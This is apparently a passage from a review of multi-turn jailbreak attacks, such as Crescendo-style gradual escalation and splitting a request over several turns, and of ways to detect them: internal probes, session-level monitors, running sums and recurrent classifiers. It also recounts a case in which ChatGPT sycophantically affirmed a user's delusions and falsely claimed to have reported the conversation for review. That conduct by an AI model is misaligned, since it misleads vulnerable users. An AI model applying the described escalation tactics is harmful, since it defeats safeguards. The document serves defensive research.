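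Harmfulness became easier to read as the conversations progressed, particularly in the models' middle and late layers. The full conversation consistently gave the strongest separation, and removing the history or compressing the conversation into one message generally weakened it. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the signal depends on both the current message and information that builds up over the conversation.

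A harmful request after harmless filler turns was harder to detect than a complete attack, which suggests that length alone doesn't strengthen the signal.

However, the rising separation could partly reflect the subject of the conversation, because the test set lacks the matched topics of the training set. Its harmless requests include how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag and the net worth of Scrooge McDuck, though a few concern more sensitive subjects, such as the meaning of doxxing. As an attack approaches a dangerous subject, it becomes easier to distinguish from most of these harmless conversations.

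Directions also worked best on the type of attack they came from. They transferred moderately well between Crescendo and ActorAttack, but less well to and from X-Teaming. Directions from different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity. The directions probably capture some of each attack's style as well as harmfulness.

### How strong is the evidence that refusal comes apart from harm?

Husieva and Alvarez found only a weak alignment between harmfulness and what they call refusal. However, their refusal direction is the average for successful attacks minus the average for failed ones. They counted an attack as successful if an automated judge scored the final reply at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks can fail for reasons other than refusal, such as a vague answer.

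We can still use this direction to test whether registering harm reliably leads to refusal. If it did, the attacks with the strongest harm signal should have failed most often, and the harmfulness direction would have a strongly negative cosine with the success direction. The two directions are only weakly aligned, which is evidence against such a tight link.

But noise also lowers the cosine between two estimated directions. If each estimate had a cosine of only 0.5 with the true direction, and the errors were independent, two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 0.25. The success direction was less consistent than the harmfulness direction across models and attacks, so some of the apparent separation between them could be measurement error. Husieva and Alvarez also took the two directions from different tokens, which may lower the cosine further.

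Husieva and Alvarez describe their results as correlational and recommend intervention experiments like those on single instructions. *HARC* (2026) describes a related intervention, a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together and improves safety without reducing general ability. This supports the idea that the link between the two signals matters. But *HARC* also reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model starts to reply, while Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks succeed without suppressing the harmfulness signal. The findings may differ because the papers study different kinds of attack or because they measure the signal differently.

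### The reply looks more benign

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that harmfulness becomes easier to read. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five successful Crescendo conversations they had written by hand. They used Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's output when its hidden states resemble those for harmful content.

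The researchers took the last, harmful reply from each conversation and kept its text fixed. They gave the model that reply first with only the message just before it, then with one earlier turn added, then with two, and so on. Because the words of the reply never changed, any change in the model's hidden states for those words had to come from the added turns.

To interpret the hidden states, the researchers trained small classifiers on harmful and harmless replies to single messages. The classifiers generally labelled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful as the researchers restored more of the conversation. With the full conversation, the reply's hidden states were closer to those of harmless replies. When the researchers replaced the conversation with the outright request and kept the same reply, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose significantly in every case.

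Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message lacks explicitly harmful context, so the model's internal state stays in a "benign" region. By the last turn, the conversation history contains everything needed for a harmful answer, but the model still represents that answer much like ordinary text.

Adding the first earlier turn usually produced the sharpest drop. This may be partly because a short follow-up question can be hard to understand alone, and a reply to an unclear question is itself unusual.

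The classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on single exchanges, but Bullwinkel and colleagues apparently split the data by token. Tokens from one reply could then appear in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the measured accuracy. They acknowledge that the classifiers may detect some difference other than harmfulness between single exchanges and conversations.

### How both findings can hold

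Husieva and Alvarez took their harmfulness directions from the end of the user's message, before the model had written anything. (Their abstract mentions the marker that ends the turn, while their methods specify the last token before it, but both come before the reply.) Bullwinkel and colleagues instead examined the tokens of the reply. The model's state after an attacker's message could therefore differ from its state after a harmless one, even though its reply still looked like an ordinary continuation of the conversation.

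The measures also differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a fixed boundary learned from single exchanges. AUROC uses no fixed boundary and measures only how often an attack scores higher than a harmless conversation. For example, suppose a score above 0.5 counts as harmful. Early in a conversation, attacks score between 0.35 and 0.55 and harmless conversations between 0.30 and 0.50, so the groups overlap. Later, attacks score between 0.20 and 0.30 and harmless conversations between 0.05 and 0.15. Every attack is now classified as benign, but AUROC is 1 because every attack scores higher than every harmless conversation.

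Husieva and Alvarez's results fit this explanation. Directions from the last turns of conversations separated attacks best overall, while directions from single requests were less consistent. A detector that uses a model's internals may therefore need training on conversations, even if the internals already contain the information it needs.

Both studies were small and used models much smaller than current commercial ones. Neither tested models that reason before replying, and neither changed the hidden states to see whether the model would then refuse. Husieva and Alvarez covered more models and attacks, while Bullwinkel and colleagues controlled their comparison better by holding the reply constant.

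### Does the model follow its own earlier replies?

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much the model's earlier replies matter. In one version, they put the whole conversation into a single user message, so nothing marked the replies as the model's own. The attack generally still worked, with nearly identical results. The earlier replies seem to affect a model even when they aren't labeled as its own.

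This counts against a version of pattern continuation in which the model stays consistent with its own earlier replies. It doesn't rule out the simpler version, because the model could still continue the pattern of helpful answers. Husieva and Alvarez found that compressing a conversation did weaken the harmfulness signal, so dividing a conversation into turns may affect how a model processes the message more than how it processes the reply.

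In another version, Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the user's messages but blocked the earlier replies from influencing the last one. In some conversations, the last reply then looked more harmful in the model's internal representations, which suggests that the earlier replies had helped make it look benign. In others, blocking them made much less difference, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence.

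*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, compares gradual escalation with a persistent attacker who rewords the same request after each refusal. Escalation worked better in conversations of similar length, so more turns alone don't explain the effect. Pattern continuation would predict this result, because the persistent attacker's history is full of refusals. Lowered vigilance would also predict it, because the persistent attacker's messages aren't mild.

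When Xiong and colleagues inserted a message that the model had refused elsewhere, the last reply became less harmful. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the insertion added both a harmful message and, most likely, a refusal.

A better experiment would keep all the user's mild messages and replace only the model's replies with polite refusals. If the model tends to continue the pattern of its earlier replies, it should then refuse the target request more often. If repeated mild messages lower its sensitivity, the replacement should make little difference. The vigilance explanation would look much stronger if the target request succeeded as often after an unrelated harmless conversation as after a gradual approach.

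### What training on conversations changed

The circuit-breaker results are some of the clearest evidence for a training gap, because most of the protection against single-message attacks didn't carry over to conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that circuit-breaker training reduced the success of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average. In their own automated tests, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Crescendo could use up to ten turns and ten retries, and the automated judge's success ratings sometimes differed from the researchers'.

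Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, tested a remedy by training an attacking model and a target model in alternation, using conversations of up to five turns. When a reply was harmful, they produced an alternative, continued both versions of the conversation to the end, and scored the endings for safety and helpfulness. Training then favoured the reply that led to the better ending. They repeated the process three times, mixing in harmless prompts to keep the target model useful.

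The failure rates fell substantially:

| Test | Zephyr 7B before | Zephyr 7B after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the trained attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| CoSafe, a multi-turn test set | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| BeaverTails, single messages | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |

The improvement extended to attacks that weren't part of the training. On Zephyr, the success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for RedQueen, both multi-turn attacks.

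If the training-gap explanation is right, safety should improve more in conversations than on single messages, but the evidence is mixed. On Zephyr, failures against the trained attacker fell by 68%, compared with 53% on single messages. On Llama 2, both fell by about 52%. Some of the benefit may come from better safety training in general, especially since Guo and colleagues describe the target model's initial safety as relatively low.

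They also compared their method with two others. MART, which trains on single exchanges, reduced the trained attacker's success rate on Zephyr from 74.5% to 48.5%. HARM, which uses multi-turn conversations, reduced it to 52.5%. Training on longer conversations therefore doesn't guarantee a better result by itself, and scoring each reply by how the conversation ends may be an important part of the new method.

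General ability barely changed. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, went from 6.76 to 6.78 for Zephyr and from 5.64 to 5.57 for Llama 2. The effect on harmless requests is less clear, because the paper's results table shows fewer mistaken refusals on a test called XSTest, but the text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal.

If training on long conversations makes a model less likely to give way, that doesn't prove a lack of such training caused the problem. The training could work by strengthening the link between harm and refusal, or by teaching the model to break a pattern of helpful replies. To isolate the effect of long conversations, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same method and the same amount of text, one on single exchanges and the other on long conversations. Comparing each copy's internal signals for harmfulness and refusal before and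 after training would then show what the longer conversations had changed.

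## Why can a check on single turns miss the harm?

Many products run a safety check, separate from the model, that receives one message or reply at a time. Training the model on long conversations doesn't give this check any more text.

Mishra and colleagues define the resulting failure, which they call conversational risk accumulation. A session S is a sequence of turns t₁ to tₙ. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole violates a policy and 0 if it doesn't. A turn-level check gives each turn a risk score g(tᵢ) from 0 to 1, while a second function, G, scores the turn using everything that came before it. The session shows risk accumulation if all three of these hold:

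- y(S) = 1
- maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ
- maxᵢ G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

Suppose the alarm threshold is τ = 0.5 for single turns and θ = 0.6 for the session. A harmful session with turn scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 never triggers the turn-level check. If G, the score that uses the history, gives the same turns 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70, it passes θ and raises an alarm at turn four.

Whether a session meets the definition depends on the check, so a session can stop qualifying if the developer installs a better classifier or lowers τ. The third condition is too easy to satisfy if G can be any function, because one that always outputs 1 would pass. The condition is meaningful only if G must also stay below θ in most harmless conversations.

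Lowering τ to catch more harm also causes more false alarms, and these add up over a conversation. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one flag.

### The same message can need opposite verdicts

Even the best possible classifier would make some mistakes if it read only the last message. Suppose one user has spent several messages arranging for carpet cleaners to visit an office. Another has described a grudge against a former employer, then asked what firms keep on site and how office alarms work. Both now ask, "When is a building like that usually empty?" The model should answer the first user, but withhold the answer from the second or ask why they want to know.

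A check f that receives only the last message q computes f(q) in both conversations, so it gives them the same verdict. Since the right verdicts differ, it must be wrong about one of them. More training can't fix this, because the input doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases. Adding the reply to the input helps only if the replies differ. If the model tells both users that offices are usually empty by eight in the evening, the last turns are identical.

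The argument also implies a minimum error rate. If a fraction p of the conversations containing this exact turn are harmful, the check's error rate on them is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the most accurate verdict is "safe", which misses every harmful case. A verdict of "unsafe" would catch the harmful conversation but also block the 999 harmless ones.

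This proves that some errors are unavoidable, but they may still be rare. Many dangerous requests are recognisable in any context. Reading the history helps only if it contains a clue. If the second user never mentions the grudge or the alarms, a check on the whole conversation has no more useful information than a check on the single turn.

### Where the harm lies

How much a turn-level check can miss depends on where the harm is.

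| Where the harm lies | Can a good check on the last turn catch it? | What the history adds |
|---|---|---|
| In a message that is unclear without the earlier ones | Only if the reply makes the meaning clear | The meaning of the request |
| In the sum of several acceptable replies | No | A record of what the model has already disclosed |
| In a last reply that is openly harmful by itself | Yes | An earlier warning |

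The office question is an example of an unclear message. Mishra and colleagues give a privacy example of a harmful sum, in which a model may refuse to reveal a protected fact about someone but disclose enough related facts over many turns for the user to work it out.

Suppose an unnamed person lives in a town of 50,000. One reply reveals their employer, which employs one resident in 100. Another reveals their neighbourhood, home to one in 50, and a third reveals a hobby shared by one in ten. Each fact alone leaves at least 500 candidates. If the facts are independent, together they leave 50,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1. A filter could classify each reply correctly and still let the user identify the person.

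A check that uses the history only to interpret the latest message could fail here too. The question about the hobby is clear without the history, so the check would have to add up what the earlier replies disclosed. Even that fails if the user spreads the questions over several conversations.

A session-level measure is much less necessary when the last reply is openly harmful. In the five-round example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the last reply contained restricted technical information and had a toxicity score of 0.80. A good policy classifier could block that reply without reading the four mild rounds before it. Many published attacks probably end this way, because their judges count an attack as successful only when a reply answers the target request. Such attacks are weak evidence that a product needs session-level measures, unless the researchers also show that a good check on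 the replies would have missed them.

A session-level measure could still raise an alarm in round three or four, before the harmful reply exists, which makes it a useful backup. If the reply check misses 10% of harmful replies, and the earlier alarm stops half of those conversations, only 5% get through. But at round four the user hasn't yet obtained anything harmful, and a curious student's conversation could look the same. Refusing to continue would be a harsh response to such weak evidence. Mishra and colleagues suggest milder ones, including a warning, a record for later review or a switch to a stricter policy. They also recommend running their session-level score alongside turn-level filters.

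### An early test of splitting requests over turns

*Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial models on 520 harmful questions, replacing each question with up to four milder ones (2.4 on average) asked over successive turns. This is closer to task splitting than to semantic progression, but it tests the same weakness. GPT-4 judged whether each conversation as a whole was harmful.

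| Model | Harmful question asked outright | Milder questions in one message | Milder questions over several turns | Conversations flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 56.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 9.6% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 12.9% | 49.2% | 4.8% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.6% | 21.7% | 81.0% | 14.3% |

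The last two columns cover questions the researchers wrote by hand. They also had GPT-4 write a set, and don't specify which set they used for the single-message test. Whichever they used, rewording alone doesn't explain the results, because both sets produced far more harmful conversations than the single messages did.

Conversations with more turns were also more likely to count as harmful, and the harmful ones had higher harm scores and longer final replies. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't assign the number of turns at random. A question that people split into four parts may differ from one they split into two, and a longer conversation gives the judge more text in which to find harm. In the later test by Song and colleagues, conversations of seven to ten turns had no consistent advantage over shorter ones.

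The moderation results suggest that giving a check the whole conversation is not enough to catch the harm. Zhou and colleagues appear to have given the moderation tool whole conversations, and it still flagged few of them. Llama Guard also received the whole conversation and flagged only 8.5% of GPT-4's conversations as unsafe. GPT-4 may have been too strict a judge, since its task was to judge whether the text was "potentially harmful". Zhou and colleagues read some of the cases themselves and agreed with GPT-4, but they don't report how many they checked.

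### Why companies gave their classifiers more context

Microsoft changed its filters in 2024, after its researchers discovered the Crescendo attack. Its standard filter couldn't detect the attack because no individual message was a threat, and keyword searches weren't enough. The company adapted its input filters to read the whole conversation so far. It reports that this change made Crescendo significantly less effective "without improving the detectors at all". That suggests the detectors had mainly lacked information, though Microsoft gives no figures. It also added a separate AI system to look for attacks, so that instructions aimed at the dialogue model would not influence the detector.

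Anthropic had a related problem when it used separate classifiers to judge messages and replies. An attacker could get a reply that looked harmless unless it was read with the message. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with its input. In tests with human attackers, successful attempts fell by more than half, but the new classifier used 50% more computing power.

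Anthropic then reduced the compute needed by checking in stages. A small probe of the model's internal activations screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to the larger classifiers. The final system adds about 1% to compute, and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attackers used many kinds of jailbreak, so these results don't show how much the change helps against gradual steering.

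OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) argues similarly that, when users are in distress or at risk of violence, a message may seem harmless while the pattern over a long conversation, or several conversations, is more worrying. Trained reviewers examine the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, but only after something has flagged the account or conversation. In any staged system, if the first stage passes every turn, the case never reaches the more careful one.

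About two weeks later, in May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training the chat model itself to use earlier warning signs. OpenAI also gave the model short "safety summaries" of relevant facts from previous conversations, kept for a limited time. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so if these are relative improvements, 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The work then covered only self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI may later extend it to biology and cybersecurity.

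A check can read the conversation history and still score each turn separately. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) uses Claude Opus 4.1 to judge each message and each reply separately, but gives it the full preceding dialogue every time. The model repeats each judgment several times, which reduces the effect of chance errors.

More context can also make a check worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of the same harmful reply looked more benign as they restored more of the preceding conversation. They studied the dialogue model itself, but a separate classifier built from a similar model might have the same weakness. That is a good reason to keep a check that reads only the reply.

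### Flags that nobody added up

Single-turn checks can detect a problem and still protect nobody. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyses more than a million words of ChatGPT conversation with Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner who gave permission for the analysis. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours. Without any attacker involved, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He took about three weeks to break free of these beliefs.

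In such cases, according to Stanford HAI, a person generally presents a grandiose or paranoid idea, the model affirms it, and the exchange escalates without the pushback a friend or therapist would normally give.

Adler ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique. OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using these classifiers. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported the conversation for human review, which it couldn't do.

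A long run of flags for agreement is much stronger evidence of a problem than a single flag, which may only mean that the user was right. Suppose the classifier flags 30% of replies in ordinary conversations, and the flags are independent. At least 17 flags in 20 replies, which matches the rate in Brooks's conversation, would occur by chance in about one of every 1.8 million sets of 20 replies. Counting flags could have identified the conversation within its first few dozen replies, if the agreement was already that constant.

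Real flags aren't independent, though. Someone who asks for encouragement before a marathon may get agreement in nearly every reply. The 30% here is also only an assumption. Before choosing a threshold, a developer would need to know how often harmless conversations produce such runs.

Serious cases are also rare, which makes them harder to detect reliably. Santa Clara University quotes OpenAI's estimate that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. If those users write as much as everyone else, about six in seven of their messages show no sign, which favours checking each user's messages together. But suppose a combined score catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 who show signs and almost 10,000 who don't, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

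Those numbers would make automatic bans a terrible response, and human review of every alarm would be expensive. They could still justify a gentler step, such as Adler's recommendation to nudge users to end long sessions and start fresh ones, which is only a minor inconvenience for a wrongly flagged user.

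## How can drift be measured over a whole conversation?

Measuring drift over many turns requires a reference point to compare each turn with and a rule for combining the comparisons into one score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use the target request as the reference point for their similarity curves. Researchers can do this because they choose the target. A company that monitors live conversations doesn't know what a user will ask for, so it needs a different reference point.

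### Choosing a reference point

The simplest substitute is the user's opening message. Distance from the opening is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the opening message and the current one, so it needs no list of harmful requests. However, it doesn't measure the direction in which the conversation has moved, only how far.

Distance from the opening message and similarity to the target request can disagree. Suppose the opening message has the embedding (1, 0) and the target request has (0.6, 0.8). One user's latest message is at (0.6, 0.8) and another's is at (0.6, −0.8). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the opening, so both conversations have moved a distance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. However, the first user has reached the target, with a similarity of 1, while the second has a target similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The measures also disagree when a conversation opens close to the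 target and stays there, because its target similarity is high throughout but its distance from the opening is almost zero.

Another option is to compare each turn with an average of known harmful requests. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* does this with gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would need to change to make a reply beginning with "Sure" more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the conversation's gradient and the average gradient for a set of unsafe prompts.

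A single average can blur different kinds of harm together. If requests about poisons are at (1, 0) and requests about hacking are at (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5). Each kind has a cosine of only 0.71 with the average, while a message about neither could score 1. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, avoid this by sorting harmful examples into clusters and using the centre of each cluster as a separate reference point, or prototype. They do the same for harmless examples, then calculate

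p = e^(−d_h/T) / (e^(−d_h/T) + e^(−d_b/T))

Here d_h is the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_b is the distance to the nearest harmless one, and T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. With T = 0.1, a message with d_h = 0.3 and d_b = 0.5 scores 0.88. If a harmless prototype on the same subject is also 0.3 away, the score drops to 0.5. Comparing messages with harmless prototypes too makes the method fairer to people who discuss sensitive subjects innocently, provided the harmless examples cover those subjects.

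Qiu and Li applied the score to the user's current message alone and to all the user's messages so far. The score classified conversations more accurately when it used all the messages. However, the attacks in that test hid words with a substitution cipher and spread the instructions over several turns. The messages in a semantic progression are readable from the start, so earlier messages may matter less or in a different way.

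A monitor with access to the model's internals can instead use a learned direction, such as the harmfulness directions in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. Like an average of known requests, this direction depends on the examples used to learn it.

### Slope and running sum

One way to summarise the similarity scores in the five-round example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues is to fit a straight line and take its slope:

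slope = Σ (t − t̄)(sₜ − s̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here sₜ is the score in round t, and the bars mark averages. The average round number is 3, so the denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The numerator is 1.57, so the slope is 0.157 per round.

Another summary is a running sum, which statisticians call CUSUM. It adds up how far each score exceeds a baseline k and never goes below zero:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

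The table compares the attack with two invented harmless conversations, using a baseline of 0.30 and an alarm threshold of 0.4. In one, a pharmacist asks several equally specific questions about storing a dangerous chemical. In the other, a student moves from general questions to specific ones.

| Round | Attack: similarity | Attack: running sum | Pharmacist: similarity | Pharmacist: running sum | Student: similarity | Student: running sum |
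|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The running sum raises an alarm in round 4 of the attack, one round before the model gives the restricted information, but it flags the pharmacist's conversation even earlier, in round 3. The slope handles the pharmacist's conversation correctly, because that series is almost flat at −0.001 per round. It does much worse with the student's conversation, which has a slope of 0.116. A threshold between 0.116 and 0.157 would separate the student's conversation from the attack, but another student's could easily have a steeper slope.

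With a baseline of 0.50, neither harmless conversation triggers the alarm. The attack's running sum becomes 0, 0, 0, 0.11 and 0.43, so the alarm comes only in round 5, after the model has given the harmful reply. A higher baseline therefore reduces false alarms but delays detection of the attack.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a running sum of risk scores instead of similarities. Its detector calculates a risk score r from a language model's internal state before the model replies, then converts it to log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)). A risk of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 1.39 and 0.99 becomes 4.60, so one very suspicious turn can count as much as several mildly suspicious ones. Without the running sum, alarms came earlier, but the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%.

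Their baseline is the average log-odds in harmless conversations, where they expect the sum to stay near zero, but this is too optimistic for long conversations. If the log-odds vary randomly around the baseline, the sum tends to rise because it can't fall below zero. With normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 1, it averages about 3.4 after 25 turns and 7.4 after 100. A baseline somewhat above the harmless average would prevent this, but the detector would respond more slowly to attacks.

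A running sum also works only if attack turns score at least slightly higher than ordinary ones, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports poor results when they don't.

Averaging over recent turns gives a steadier measurement but is slow to show changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) mainly uses a 20-turn average, which can't be computed until turn 20. That may suit the study of gradual changes in long conversations, but it would miss a five-round attack.

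*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treats a conversation as a path through embedding space. Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages, displacement is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last, and directness is displacement divided by path length. Directness can also be computed from a series of similarity scores. The attack's scores move by 0.64 in total and end 0.64 from where they began, so the directness is 1. The pharmacist's scores move by 0.08 and end where they began, so the directness is 0. The student's directness is also 1, so this measure has the same weakness as the slope.

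Another problem with path length is that it grows with every message that differs from the last. Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks. Failed attacks used all eight permitted turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average, so path length alone largely distinguished the two. They recommend reporting results both with and without equalising conversation length. They compared successful attacks only with failed ones, not with harmless conversations.

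### Three signals in one score

Mishra and colleagues combine distance from the opening with two other signals, to cover attacks that similarity alone would miss. Their distance signal is

S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

where e₀ is the embedding of the purpose the user states at the start, and eₜ is the embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t.

The second signal adds up sensitive disclosures. For each person, organisation or other entity, the monitor keeps a list of facts that could come out. Each fact has a weight: 0.05 for public information, 0.10 for internal, 0.20 for confidential and 0.35 for restricted. The signal is

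S₂(t) = Σₖ wₖ aₖ² / Σₖ Wₖ

For entity k, wₖ is the total weight of the facts disclosed so far, Wₖ is the total weight of all the listed facts, and aₖ is the share of the listed facts already disclosed. Squaring aₖ makes the score rise faster as a profile nears completion.

For example, the list for one person might contain a name and employer at 0.05 each, a role at 0.10, a location and contact details at 0.20 each, and a daily schedule at 0.35, for a total of 0.95. After the model has disclosed the name, employer and role, S₂ is 0.20 × 0.5² / 0.95, or about 0.05. Adding the location raises S₂ to 0.19, the contact details to 0.44 and the schedule to 1. This measure suits cases in which replies that are acceptable individually identify someone when combined.

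The third signal looks for declining refusals. Each reply gets a 1 if it refuses or hedges and a 0 if it complies, and

S₃(t) = −slope of these values over a sliding window

The default window is six turns. If six replies score 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, where 1 marks a refusal, the slope is −0.2 and S₃ is 0.2. (At one point the paper assigns the 1 to compliant replies, but that would give the signal the wrong sign.) The paper uses a list of keywords to identify refusals, so this signal has the same weaknesses as other methods that judge replies by stock phrases.

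Mishra and colleagues put the three signals on a common scale and add them up:

score = 0.35 × (S₁ / 2) + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and κ controls how steep it is. The weights are defaults that a company can change, and the default warning level is 0.45.

This sum is poorly suited to measuring semantic progression. Suppose a conversation moves to an unrelated subject, so that S₁ is 1, and the model never refuses. Refusals then cannot decline, so S₃ is 0 and its logistic value is 0.5. For S₂, the released code counts people, organisations, places and identifying strings such as email addresses, so technical instructions that contain none of these leave it at 0. The score is then 0.175 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.275, well below the warning threshold. A harmless change of subject, such as from holiday plans to tax returns, would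 get the same score.

Mishra and colleagues present the weighted sum as a way to diagnose which signal has moved. For detection, they feed the signals into a trained network.

### Carrying a state from turn to turn

That network is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which stores a list of numbers called a state and updates it after every turn. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use the same kind of network. Their system converts each user message into an embedding eₜ, then calculates

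zₜ = σ(W_z eₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)
rₜ = σ(W_r eₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)
h̃ₜ = tanh(W eₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)
hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

The state after turn t is hₜ, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Training sets the values of W, U and b. The reset gate, rₜ, controls how much of the old state goes into a proposed new state, h̃ₜ. The update gate, zₜ, sets how far to move from the old state towards the proposed one.

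For example, one entry of the state might rise with suspicious messages. If its old value is 0.2, the proposed value is 0.8 and the update gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Two more turns with the same proposal and gate would raise it to 0.46 and then 0.55. The value can climb without any single turn being alarming. A running sum can also build up over turns, but it uses one number and a fixed baseline, while each layer of DeepContext's GRU has a state of 2,048 numbers and recalculates its gates at every turn.

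A classifier then computes a risk score from the state and the current message's embedding. Including the current message separately lets the system react immediately to an openly harmful request, even if the state has barely changed.

This design also takes less computation than reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn. Over 20 turns, a classifier that starts from the beginning each time processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns of text, while a recurrent network processes 20. However, the network can't recover earlier information that its state didn't preserve. DeepContext's encoder also processes only the user's messages, so it can't add up what the model has disclosed in its replies.

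Mishra and colleagues give their GRU eight numbers per turn instead of an embedding of the text. These include the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number and the score from any existing turn-level filter. Because the GRU could use the turn number as a shortcut, they add a training penalty for encoding the conversation's length in its state.

Their training labels create a different risk, because every turn in an attack session is labelled unsafe, including the harmless first one. Later turns carry more weight (in an eight-turn session, the last counts eight times as much as the first), but the network can still lower its training error by recognising how the benchmark's attacks usually begin. An alarm in the opening turns may therefore reflect the style of the synthetic data more than any accumulated risk.

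### How far ordinary conversations drift

Any of these methods needs a threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on how much harmless conversations drift. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied whether models gradually stop following their original instructions. At each turn, they compared the test model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

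D = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

where q(y) is the test model's probability for token y and p(y) is GPT-4.1's. If only two tokens are possible, and the test model gives them 90% and 10% while GPT-4.1 gives each 50%, D is 0.37. If the probabilities match, D is 0.

In one experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules: three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Each new message encouraged the model to break those rules, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers in simulated shopping and airline-booking conversations from a benchmark called τ-bench. In both experiments, divergence mostly fluctuated around a level instead of growing without limit. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

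Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force that pulls a model back towards an equilibrium. They fit the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD, which puts the equilibrium at −a/b. Reminders don't reliably lower the estimated equilibrium. In the rewriting task, they lowered it from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

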